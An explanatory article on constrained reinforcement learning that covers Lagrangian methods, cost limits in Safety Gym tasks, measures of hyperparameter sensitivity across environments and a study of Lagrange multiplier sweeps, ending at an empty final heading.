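# Hyperparameter sensitivity in safe reinforcement learning, and why results from simple scenarios often fail to carry over to complex ones

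## Constrained reinforcement learning and the settings chosen by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning, or constrained reinforcement learning, adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions. Training then aims to maximize reward while keeping the average cost under a set limit. Researchers study this approach for robots, self-driving cars, power grids and medical treatment, where an agent that pursues reward alone could do harm. Most of the published evidence comes from small simulated tasks and depends on settings that people choose by hand before training starts.

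### A robot, its goals and its hazards

A typical task comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for testing such agents. A small robot named Point moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It must reach a marked circle, the goal, which moves to a new place each time the robot arrives. The floor is scattered with hazards, circles that the robot should avoid but can drive across.

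One attempt, called an episode, lasts 1,000 time steps. At each step the robot earns a little reward for getting closer to the goal, plus a bonus for reaching it. It also incurs a cost of 1 if it is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei shuffled the layout before every episode so that an agent could not succeed by memorising one route.

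The robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. In practice the policy is a neural network (Ray and colleagues used a small one, with two hidden layers of 256 units), and training adjusts the numbers inside it. The shortest way to the next goal often runs through a hazard, so maximizing reward conflicts with limiting cost. A robot can collect a lot of reward by ignoring cost and driving through hazards, or avoid all cost by parking on clear ground and never reaching the goal.

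### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write such a problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP consists of the possible states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a limit for each cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

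Write π for a policy, J_R(π) for the total reward it earns in an episode on average, J_C(π) for the total cost it incurs on average, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

With d = 25, the Point robot may spend an average of up to 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. The best policy under this limit is sometimes partly random. If a fast route slightly exceeds the limit and a slower one avoids hazards, an agent can meet the limit exactly by choosing between them at random with the right probabilities.

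Instead of setting a limit, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every step the agent spends in a hazard. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can work out before training how safe the agent will be under a given penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer specifies the safety requirement directly, in units that a person can check.

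### The usual test tasks and their limit of 25

Safety Gym combines three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination comes at level 0 without unsafe elements, level 1 with some and level 2 with many, so levels 1 and 2 provide 18 environments with constraints. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot doing the goal task at level 1. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after a software component it relied on lost support. It also added robots and tasks, including velocity tasks in which simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for running and incur cost for running too fast. Ray and colleagues deliberately left the cost limit d out of the Safety Gym environments because they thought a system's human designer should choose it. They set d =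 25 in all their constrained experiments, Ji and colleagues kept that value, and it remains the common choice.

### What a limit on an average leaves open

J_C is an average over episodes, so it can stay within the limit d even when individual episodes far exceed d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a limit of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100, and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, averages 10. This is well within the limit, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit.

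They then looked for this pattern in trained agents by running each policy for 100 episodes and averaging the cost of the ten worst. On PointGoal1, a standard method called constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, which was within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across five standard methods and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the CPO result is a clearer example of a policy with an acceptable mean cost and dangerous individual episodes.

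An average can also hide how severe events are. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on expected cost treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. If the designer assigns a catastrophe 1,000 units of cost and it happens once in 10,000 episodes, it adds only 0.1 to the average cost per episode.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list formulations stricter than a limit on average cost, including limits on the probability of entering an unsafe state, limits on total cost that must hold with probability one, and limits that apply at every step. They say the average is popular because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can add the two together.

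### The Lagrangian and its update

That addition is the basis of Lagrangian methods, the most common family in safe reinforcement learning. They replace the hard limit with a charge. For every unit by which average cost exceeds d, the objective falls by an amount λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

If λ is fixed, λd is a constant that no policy can change, so the policy that maximises L also maximises J_R − λJ_C. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent receives r − λc at each step, where r is the reward and c the cost, and any standard algorithm can work on it. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price. At λ = 0.5, each step in a hazard takes half a point off the robot's reward.

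To see how λ brings the limit back, imagine an opponent who picks λ so as to make L as small as possible. Against a policy that violates the limit, J_C − d is positive and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. Against a policy that stays within the limit, the best the opponent can do is λ = 0 (or any λ at all, if cost equals the limit exactly), which leaves plain J_R. A policy that does well against this opponent therefore solves the original problem. In practice algorithms reverse the order: they find the best policy for a given λ and then look for the λ that makes this best value smallest. Mathematicians call that version the dual problem. Since L changes with λ at the rate −(J_C − d), a small step downhill gives the basic update:

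λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here J_C is the average cost over recent episodes, and η, the multiplier's learning rate, sets how strongly λ responds to the gap between cost and limit. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for being unsafe. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses a starting value of λ = 1.0 and η = 0.035. If the Point robot's average cost is 60 against a limit of 25, the formula raises λ by 0.035 × 35, to 2.225. If cost then drops to 15, λ falls by 0.35, to 1.875. Training alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, and the theory requires the multiplier to change more slowly. More elaborate update rules, such as PID control, are meant to damp the swings this rule can produce. Since λ responds only after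 the agent has incurred cost, the agent can exceed the limit at any point in training, and Spoor and colleagues stress that Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce constraints.

### A right multiplier exists

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the dual problem has the same best value as the original problem if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies all the limits with a margin. A right λ therefore exists, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

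Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights by hand can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects a weight to the resulting behaviour. They extend the theorem to neural networks, with a gap proportional to the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. However, most networks in use output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution over actions, so they cannot imitate every policy. The convergence result for the update also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for every λ it encounters, which is a strong assumption for a deep network on a hard task.

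Even the right λ may not single out the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each place solves the problem, but no fixed weights on the regions reliably produce this behaviour. If a visit to either region is worth exactly as much as a visit to the base, every policy scores the same. With any other weights, the best-scoring policy neglects at least one region. The paper proposes letting λ keep changing after training and giving the policy the current value of λ as an input.

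The theorem also applies to only one environment with one set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is nonzero when the policy has to stay safe across a range of possible dynamics. The gap closes when that range shrinks to a single known model.

### What a researcher sets by hand

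A setting that someone fixes before training, and that is not part of the policy the agent learns, is a hyperparameter. Some hyperparameters are shared with ordinary reinforcement learning, some exist only because of the safety limit, and the design of the cost signal is a choice of its own. Spoor and colleagues trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Their main choices were these:

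| Kind | Setting | What it does | Value in Spoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Learning rate | Size of each adjustment to the networks | 0.0003 |
| Shared | Clip range | How far one update may move the policy | 0.2 |
| Shared | Entropy bonus | Extra credit for varied actions, to encourage exploration | 0 |
| Shared | Discount | Weight of later steps relative to earlier ones | 0.99 |
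| Safety | Initial λ | Price of cost at the start of training | 1.0 |
| Safety | η | Speed at which that price changes | 0.035 |
| Safety | Cost limit d | Average cost allowed per episode | 10 and 25 (navigation); 25 and 400 (velocity) |
| Cost signal | Definition of c | What counts as unsafe, and how much | Taken from the environment |

Shared settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, can determine whether a safe method works at all. *CRAX*, a 2026 benchmark, found in its own sweeps that reward depended mostly on the shared settings. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a Lagrangian baseline whose policy network has a learning rate of 0.0003 on the velocity tasks. The same rate reduced return to about zero on PointGoal1, where the baseline needed a rate of 0.000005, sixty times smaller. Discounting also creates a mismatch between training and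 evaluation. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they tested train their value estimates on discounted totals, whereas evaluation adds up the undiscounted cost of the episode.

Safety settings vary even more from task to task. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses cost limits of 25 for velocity tasks, 10 for navigation and 0.01 for the driving simulator SMARTS, with an initial λ of 1, 0.001 and 1 respectively. Tetteh and Fleming held λ constant during training in their own method, and needed values from 0.06 on one navigation task to 30 on a velocity task. They attribute this range to the scale of the rewards, which run to tens in navigation and to thousands in the velocity tasks. Scale also affects η, because it multiplies a gap measured in units of cost. If an episode becomes twice as long while the share of unsafe steps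 and the limit stay the same, any existing violation more than doubles, and so does the resulting jump in λ.

The cost signal is easy to overlook because the benchmark usually supplies it. In Safety Gym the default is 1 for a step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, but a designer could also assign higher costs to deeper intrusions or harder impacts. Changing the cost function can make settings that worked before work badly. An earlier method called CAL performed 20 network updates per step of experience, in experiments where the cost depended on the robot's speed. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* reports that with 0/1 costs this many updates quickly make the policy over-cautious, and uses one update per step instead. A cost function can also be wrong. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of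 specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They conjecture in response that a rule such as never striking a person should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward does.

### Method transfer, policy transfer and tuning on the test task

A result can "carry over" in two senses. In method transfer, a researcher uses the same algorithm and settings to train a new policy on a new task, for example by reusing the λ, η and learning rate that worked for PointGoal1 on the button task. In policy transfer, the researcher runs an already trained policy in an environment it did not train in, such as a floor with twice as many hazards or a physical robot with worn motors. Success at one implies little about the other, because an algorithm that trains well on every task may still produce policies that fail when the floor changes, and a robust policy may have taken weeks of tuning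 to produce.

The standard benchmarks provide little evidence about either. Safety Gym randomizes its layouts, so a good score shows that a policy can handle new arrangements of the same kind. But training and evaluation draw on the same distribution of layouts, and Ray and colleagues did not divide the layouts into training and test sets. They proposed two transfer experiments as future work, one that changes only the safety requirements and one that changes only the task. Ji and colleagues warn that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer well to complex real-world applications.

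Tuning on the test task can make a method look more portable than it is. The researcher tries many settings on the task that supplies the published score and reports the best result. Ray and colleagues say that they hand-tuned each class of algorithm to get reasonable performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes tuning a Lagrangian baseline this way on two maps. For each map, the researchers tried several cost limits and multiplier step sizes, and kept the combination with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. In one row of the sweep for the larger map, return fell from 0.607 at a step size of 0.01 to 0.405, 0.203 and then 0.000 as the step size rose to 0.15. Choosing the best combination favors the baseline, which is reasonable for a comparison on those two maps, but the result is a poor predictor of how that combination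 would perform on a third map where nobody has run a sweep.

A more careful practice is to fix a selection rule in advance and apply it only to training tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the upper bound on λ this way. The same rule gave a bound of 1 in a simple grid task, 10 for a car robot seeking goals and 30 for the Point robot. For the car, no value was acceptable under a companion rule for choosing a constant λ, so the authors used the one that came closest.

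## Measuring how much a result depends on tuning for each environment

A published score belongs to an algorithm with specific settings. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this combination a fully specified algorithm and compare it to a subspecies of laboratory rat. An algorithm whose settings are still open is more like the whole species, because its behavior can vary widely with the settings. Researchers who tune the settings separately for each environment learn how well the algorithm can perform when tuned well, but not how much of that performance came from the tuning.

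*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) proposed a way to measure that share. The paper covers ordinary reinforcement learning, without costs or limits, so its measure needs an addition before it applies to safe reinforcement learning.

### 625 settings in five environments

The study searched over four hyperparameters of PPO: the learning rate of the policy network, the learning rate of the value network (which estimates how much reward will follow from a state), the entropy bonus, and a trace parameter. The trace parameter controls how far the algorithm relies on rewards it has received before it falls back on its own estimates. Papers usually write it as λ, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. Each hyperparameter could take five values, which gives 5⁴ = 625 settings.

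Adkins and colleagues tested plain PPO and six modified versions in five environments from the physics simulator Brax: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. They ran every hyperparameter setting of each algorithm 200 times in each environment, which took over 4.3 million training runs and about 4.5 years of GPU time.

The best settings differed even among these fairly similar environments, all of which reward a simulated body for moving. For plain PPO, the best entropy bonus was 0.001 on Hopper and Swimmer but 0.1 on Walker2d. The best learning rate for the policy network was a tenth as large on Hopper as on the other four.

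### The sensitivity formula

Returns in different environments are not comparable as they stand. Plain PPO's best setting averaged a return of about 2,312 on HalfCheetah and 33 on Swimmer, so a simple average would ignore Swimmer almost entirely. Adkins and colleagues therefore rescale each result by the spread of results in its own environment:

Γ(h, e) = (p(h, e) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

Here p(h, e) is the average return that setting h earns during training in environment e, and p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the performances observed there. A score near 0 is poor for that environment and a score near 1 is among the best. The sensitivity Φ of an algorithm is then:

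Φ = mean over e of [max over h of Γ(h, e)] − max over h of [mean over e of Γ(h, e)]

The first term is the average score when each environment gets its own best setting. The second is the average score of the best single setting for all of them. A toy example with three settings and two environments shows the difference:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
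| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Best in each environment | 1.0 (A) | 0.9 (B) | 0.95 |

Tuning for each environment gives 0.95, and the best fixed setting, C, gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.25. Setting C is not the best choice in either environment, so a researcher who tuned on only one of them would not pick it.

The 200 runs per setting matter because the highest of 625 noisy averages is usually a little above that setting's true average. The first term takes this maximum separately in each environment, while the second takes it once, over scores already averaged across environments. With too few runs, noise would inflate the first term more than the second and make an algorithm look more sensitive than it is.

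An algorithm can have low sensitivity and still perform poorly. For example, one that scores 0.1 in every environment under every setting has a sensitivity of zero. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the tuned score.

### Advantage normalization raised both numbers

The six modified versions of PPO all rescale a quantity in the algorithm, and practitioners often expect this to make tuning easier. Three of them rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior in the same state. PPO uses advantages to determine which actions to make more likely. The size of the advantages depends on the environment's rewards, so putting them on a common scale should let one learning rate work in many environments.

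All three forms of advantage normalization raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. The common form, which subtracts the mean of each batch of advantages and divides by their standard deviation, raised the tuned score more than sensitivity. The other two, which divide by the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles of recent returns, raised sensitivity more than the tuned score. The best fixed score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so these two forms did worse than plain PPO when each method used its best single setting. Percentile scaling would therefore help someone who can tune for every environment but not someone who must use one setting for all of them.

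No version improved both the tuned score and the sensitivity. Rescaling the network's observations to zero mean may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell. Compressing the value network's targets with a logarithm lowered the tuned score, although Adkins and colleagues note that their environments may not vary enough in reward size to show its benefits.

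### How many settings need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity but take very different amounts of work to tune. One may need a new learning rate in each environment, while the other needs new values for a dozen interacting hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues quantify this difference with a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must vary between environments, with the rest kept at the best fixed setting, to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

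In the toy example, the threshold is 95% of 0.95, or about 0.90. If tuning only the learning rate raised the average from 0.70 to 0.91, the effective dimensionality would be one. For some versions of PPO, performance leveled off after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it kept rising almost linearly. The most useful hyperparameter to tune also varied by algorithm. For plain PPO it was the trace parameter, and for both kinds of percentile scaling it was the value network's learning rate.

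### Easy environments lower the score

Both measures depend on which environments are included. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by including easy environments where every setting does well. In the toy example, adding a third environment where A, B and C all score 0.9 would cut the sensitivity from 0.25 to about 0.17. Percentile normalization offers some protection because it stretches small differences in an easy environment across the whole scale. How the search values are spaced and how scores are normalized also affect the result.

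*Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) compared four tasks and found that HalfCheetah was the most sensitive to the learning rate and discount, while performance on simpler tasks such as InvertedPendulum (balancing a pole) stayed stable across most of the range. A benchmark of simple tasks could therefore make an algorithm look less sensitive than it would be on harder ones. To check whether their choice of environments affected their own results, Adkins and colleagues recalculated them five times, leaving out a different environment each time. The versions mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO, which supports the finding for simulated bodies of this kind but not for navigation or driving.

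### One setting for a whole benchmark

Reporting only the second term of the formula takes less computation. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) set out four steps for doing this in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers run every setting a few times in every environment, convert the results to a common scale, choose the setting with the highest average, and then run that setting many more times. On this scale, a result's score is the share of all results in the same environment that it beats, so 0.25 means it beats a quarter of them.

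They tested the procedure with four algorithms on six small control tasks, using 250 runs of every setting as the reference. They then simulated 10,000 papers by resampling from these runs. Tuning for each environment with three runs per setting gave the wrong ranking of the algorithms in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 54% on Cliff World. With 30 runs per setting, the error rates were still 22% and 14%. The cross-environment procedure found the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 cases, using only three runs per setting to select hyperparameters and 250 runs for the final evaluation. That ranking is based on the average over the six tasks, and rankings on individual tasks were less consistent.

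DeepQ, a neural network method, looked reliable when tuned for each task, but its best single setting did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander because it traded performance on those two tasks for better performance on the others. Across the four algorithms, the loss from using one setting reached almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some simulated experiments.

Another test by Patterson and colleagues is directly relevant to method transfer. They chose settings on two randomly selected tasks and then evaluated them on all six. The algorithms' ranking varied widely with the choice of the two tasks, even with 100 runs per setting. More runs cannot fix this, because they only make the estimates for the two sampled tasks more precise.

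### 160,000 trained policies

Another large study of tuning covers offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior without acting in the environment during training. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, trying about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. Half of the datasets come from continuous control tasks such as robot movement, and the other half have discrete actions and come mainly from Atari games.

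The tuning budget changed which algorithm appeared best. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL ranked below the algorithm BCQ when both used their published settings, and above it after tuning. In continuous control, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher can therefore find a good setting for each method and still misjudge which method is better.

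Running more seeds does not solve this problem. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations they examined. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter most once the search has found good settings.

Unequal tuning budgets can distort comparisons in safe reinforcement learning too. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) ran a hyperparameter search for only one baseline, because the gains in that baseline's multiplier update had no established default. The paper acknowledges that this favored the baseline over the new method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily the same settings.

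Omi and colleagues also found that one to three hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the association with performance, but which ones mattered often differed between environments. For ACT, a method that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of the sequence mattered more on a kitchen task and on two datasets with a simulated humanoid. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. The study measured importance by rank correlation, which detects steady rises or falls in performance but can miss a hyperparameter whose best value lies in the middle of the range, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

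Good settings partly transferred to new environments. For each algorithm, Omi and colleagues pooled the best 10% of trials from many environments, took the median value of each hyperparameter, and tested these medians on 25 environments outside the pool. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 matches the policy that produced the data, the average of the middle half of scores rose from 0.47 with the software library's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the pooled settings achieved about half of its gain over the defaults. This is more encouraging than the result from tuning on two tasks, probably because the pool was much larger. However, these algorithms learn from recorded data, so they do not face the problem of exploring safely while they train.

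### Adding a cost limit

All of these measurements concern reward. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024) introduced a related score for how consistently a choice of settings holds up across training regimes, also for unconstrained agents. If such measures were applied unchanged to safe reinforcement learning, settings that collect reward by ignoring cost would score higher.

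A safe version has to restrict both terms of the sensitivity formula to feasible settings, those whose average cost stays within a stated limit d. The first term would take the best feasible setting in each environment. The second would consider only settings that are feasible in every environment. Suppose the three toy settings also incur costs, with d = 25:

| Setting | Environment 1: score, cost | Environment 2: score, cost | Feasible in both |
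|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 20 | 0.2, 60 | No |
| B | 0.3, 15 | 0.9, 20 | Yes |
| C | 0.7, 22 | 0.7, 31 | No |

Tuning for each environment still gives 0.95. But C, the best fixed setting on reward alone, exceeds the limit in environment 2. Only B is feasible in both environments, with a mean score of 0.60, so the sensitivity rises from 0.25 to 0.35. If B's cost in environment 1 were 30, no fixed setting would be feasible and the second term would be undefined. That outcome is worth reporting because it means the method cannot meet the limits without tuning for each task.

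Parts of such a measure already exist. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a standard test that counts a policy as safe if its average episode cost divided by the limit is at most 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a stricter score called safe reward, which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. This avoids an undefined result, but the score suits tasks that allow no violations better than tasks with a cost limit of 25.

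Researchers would also have to fix the limits before tuning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) normally sets each task's limit according to its difficulty. When the researchers applied a limit of 20 to all the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, every method's returns on the Push and Button tasks fell to near zero, and the methods became impossible to tell apart. Different limits for different tasks are reasonable if they express a safety requirement. But if researchers relax a limit until the algorithm performs well, the limit becomes another hyperparameter tuned for each environment, and the sensitivity score would not account for it.

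Some researchers would object to using a single number. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, warns that merging reward and violations into one score can hide the trade-off between them. It first identifies the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both measures, then checks which of them does best over the widest range of weightings. A feasibility condition at one limit can also hide differences, because a method may need little tuning at d = 25 and a great deal at d = 5. Repeating the calculation at several limits would reveal this, but would take more computation.

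As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a sensitivity score that both compares environments and requires feasibility. The closest precedent is *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* by Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022). They plotted the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation for many settings of three algorithms in a small gridworld. They chose the setting with the smallest shortfall among those that met the constraint with little to spare. Results for two established algorithms varied widely across settings, while results for their own method, which adapts its step sizes by a rule borrowed from betting, varied much less. They also reran the algorithms at discounts of 0.8 and 0.7 with the settings chosen at 0.9, a small test of whether settings still work when the problem changes. But they selected settings separately for the gridworld and for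 a pole-balancing task, and never calculated how much performance would be lost by using a single setting for both. *CRAX* also reports both reward and cost in its sweeps, but separately for each task.

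## The Lagrange multiplier swept across eight tasks

Of the settings that exist only because of a cost limit, the Lagrange multiplier λ most directly affects the trade-off between reward and cost. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues measured this effect on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot: Goal, Button, Push and Circle (driving around a circle without crossing a boundary). The other four are velocity tasks with the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

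On every task they trained agents at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the one before, with ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. At two cost limits per task, they also compared keeping λ at the best fixed value, adjusting it with the basic update, and adjusting it with PID control. The whole study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours. Returns and costs are averages over the last 5% of training.

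### The best fixed value for each task and limit

To find the best fixed λ for a limit, Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curve of cost against λ and took the point where it crosses the limit:

| Task | Best fixed λ at limit 25 | Best fixed λ at the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
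| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

At a limit of 25, the best λ on Button is almost six times the best λ on Push. The best λ also changes with the limit, tripling on Push when the limit drops from 25 to 10. The value of 0.07 for Hopper is below the lowest λ in the sweep, so it appears to be an extrapolation.

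Reward scale may explain much of the spread in Tetteh and Fleming's multipliers, but not all of it. Many implementations already weight reward and cost by λ in a standard way. The code library documented in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, for example, subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ. Spoor and colleagues added a scaling factor that gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy at λ = 1 in every task. The best values of λ still varied, but less than Tetteh and Fleming's multipliers did. The two studies used different methods and tasks, so the comparison is not direct.

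### Return-cost frontiers and their slopes

Plotting return against cost for all 25 values of λ gives an estimate of the return-cost frontier, the curve of the highest return achievable at each level of cost. Its slope is the return lost per unit of cost when the limit is tightened. If the slope is 0.5, lowering the limit by 10 reduces return by about 5. Spoor and colleagues argue that this slope, rather than the number d, determines how restrictive a safety requirement is. Where the frontier is flat, a designer can tighten the limit with little loss of return.

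The frontier between return and cost differs in shape across Circle, Button and Hopper. On Circle, it is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond that, so lowering the limit from 40 to 30 reduces return only a little, while lowering it from 20 to 10 reduces it a lot. On Button, the frontier is close to a straight line, so return rises by about the same amount for each unit of cost. On Hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

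The Hopper curve turns from flat to steep, so it cannot be the true frontier. An agent could choose at random between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one at the start of each episode, and so reach, on average, any point on the straight line between them. The best achievable curve therefore never falls below such a line, but the Hopper curve does. Either training missed the best policies in the middle of the range, or averaging distorted the curve. In a related anomaly, return on Hopper and Push rises slightly over part of the range as λ increases, which Spoor and colleagues suspect comes from smoothing across very different seeds.

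Slopes are also difficult to compare between tasks because they depend on the scales of return and cost. Multiplying a task's rewards by ten would make its frontier ten times steeper without changing the best policy at any limit. The velocity tasks generally have steeper frontiers than the navigation tasks, and Spoor and colleagues call them more restrictive, though they attribute the difference in slope to these scales. The slope is more informative within one task, as a guide to which limits are demanding. Spoor and colleagues add that the slope does not show how hard the task is to learn.

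### No update rule won throughout

On Goal with a limit of 10, PID control reached a return of 22.3 with a cost of 27.5, almost three times the limit. The basic update reached a return of only 6.6, but its cost of 9.1 was within the limit. None of the three methods met the usual limit of 25 on Goal. On Circle, also with a limit of 25, the fixed λ had a cost of 4.8, well below the limit.

The velocity tasks show how the winner changes. Each cell gives return, then cost:

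| Task and limit | Fixed λ | Basic update | PID control | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292; 6.3 | 1,683; 24.5 | 1,444; 26.6 | Basic update |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980; 429 | 1,683; 358 | 1,713; 347 | PID control |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 | 3,128; 22.6 | 3,132; 29.8 | Basic update |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334; 410 | 3,400; 382 | 4,089; 418 | Basic update |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862; 4.8 | 2,746; 22.3 | 2,965; 16.8 | PID control |
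| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089; 284 | 2,940; 315 | 3,366; 387 | Fixed λ |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 | 3,387; 27.8 | 3,332; 18.6 | PID control |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506 | 2,727; 323 | 2,204; 377 | Basic update |

On three of these four tasks, changing only the limit changes the winner. Some wins are also fragile. The fixed λ wins on HalfCheetah at a limit of 400 with a mean cost of 284, but the standard deviation across seeds is 428, so some runs must have gone far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method can perform well on average over ten seeds even when individual runs violate the constraint.

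The Ant results also show that training itself is part of the problem. Both adaptive rules earned less at a limit of 400 than at a limit of 25. Loosening the limit cannot lower the best achievable return, because every policy that satisfies a limit of 25 also satisfies a limit of 400.

### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, was titled *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and covered only the four navigation tasks at a limit of 25. Its main conclusion favored automatic updates. The basic update matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push, which the paper attributed to training proceeding very differently when λ can change.

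The later version added four tasks and a second limit, and concluded more cautiously that the best method depends on the task and the limit, and that a single limit cannot show how good an algorithm is. The first version also described PID control as highly sensitive to its settings. The later version tested only one PID setting, which it lists as a limitation, so its results cannot show how much tuning would improve PID control.

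Another limitation is that nearly all the runs used PPO. A small check on Circle with SAC (soft actor-critic), using 15 values of λ and five seeds, produced a frontier with a different shape and a worse trade-off than PPO's. The measured curves therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the task, and a limit that is easy to meet with PPO may be hard to meet with SAC.

### Two policies and a limit between them

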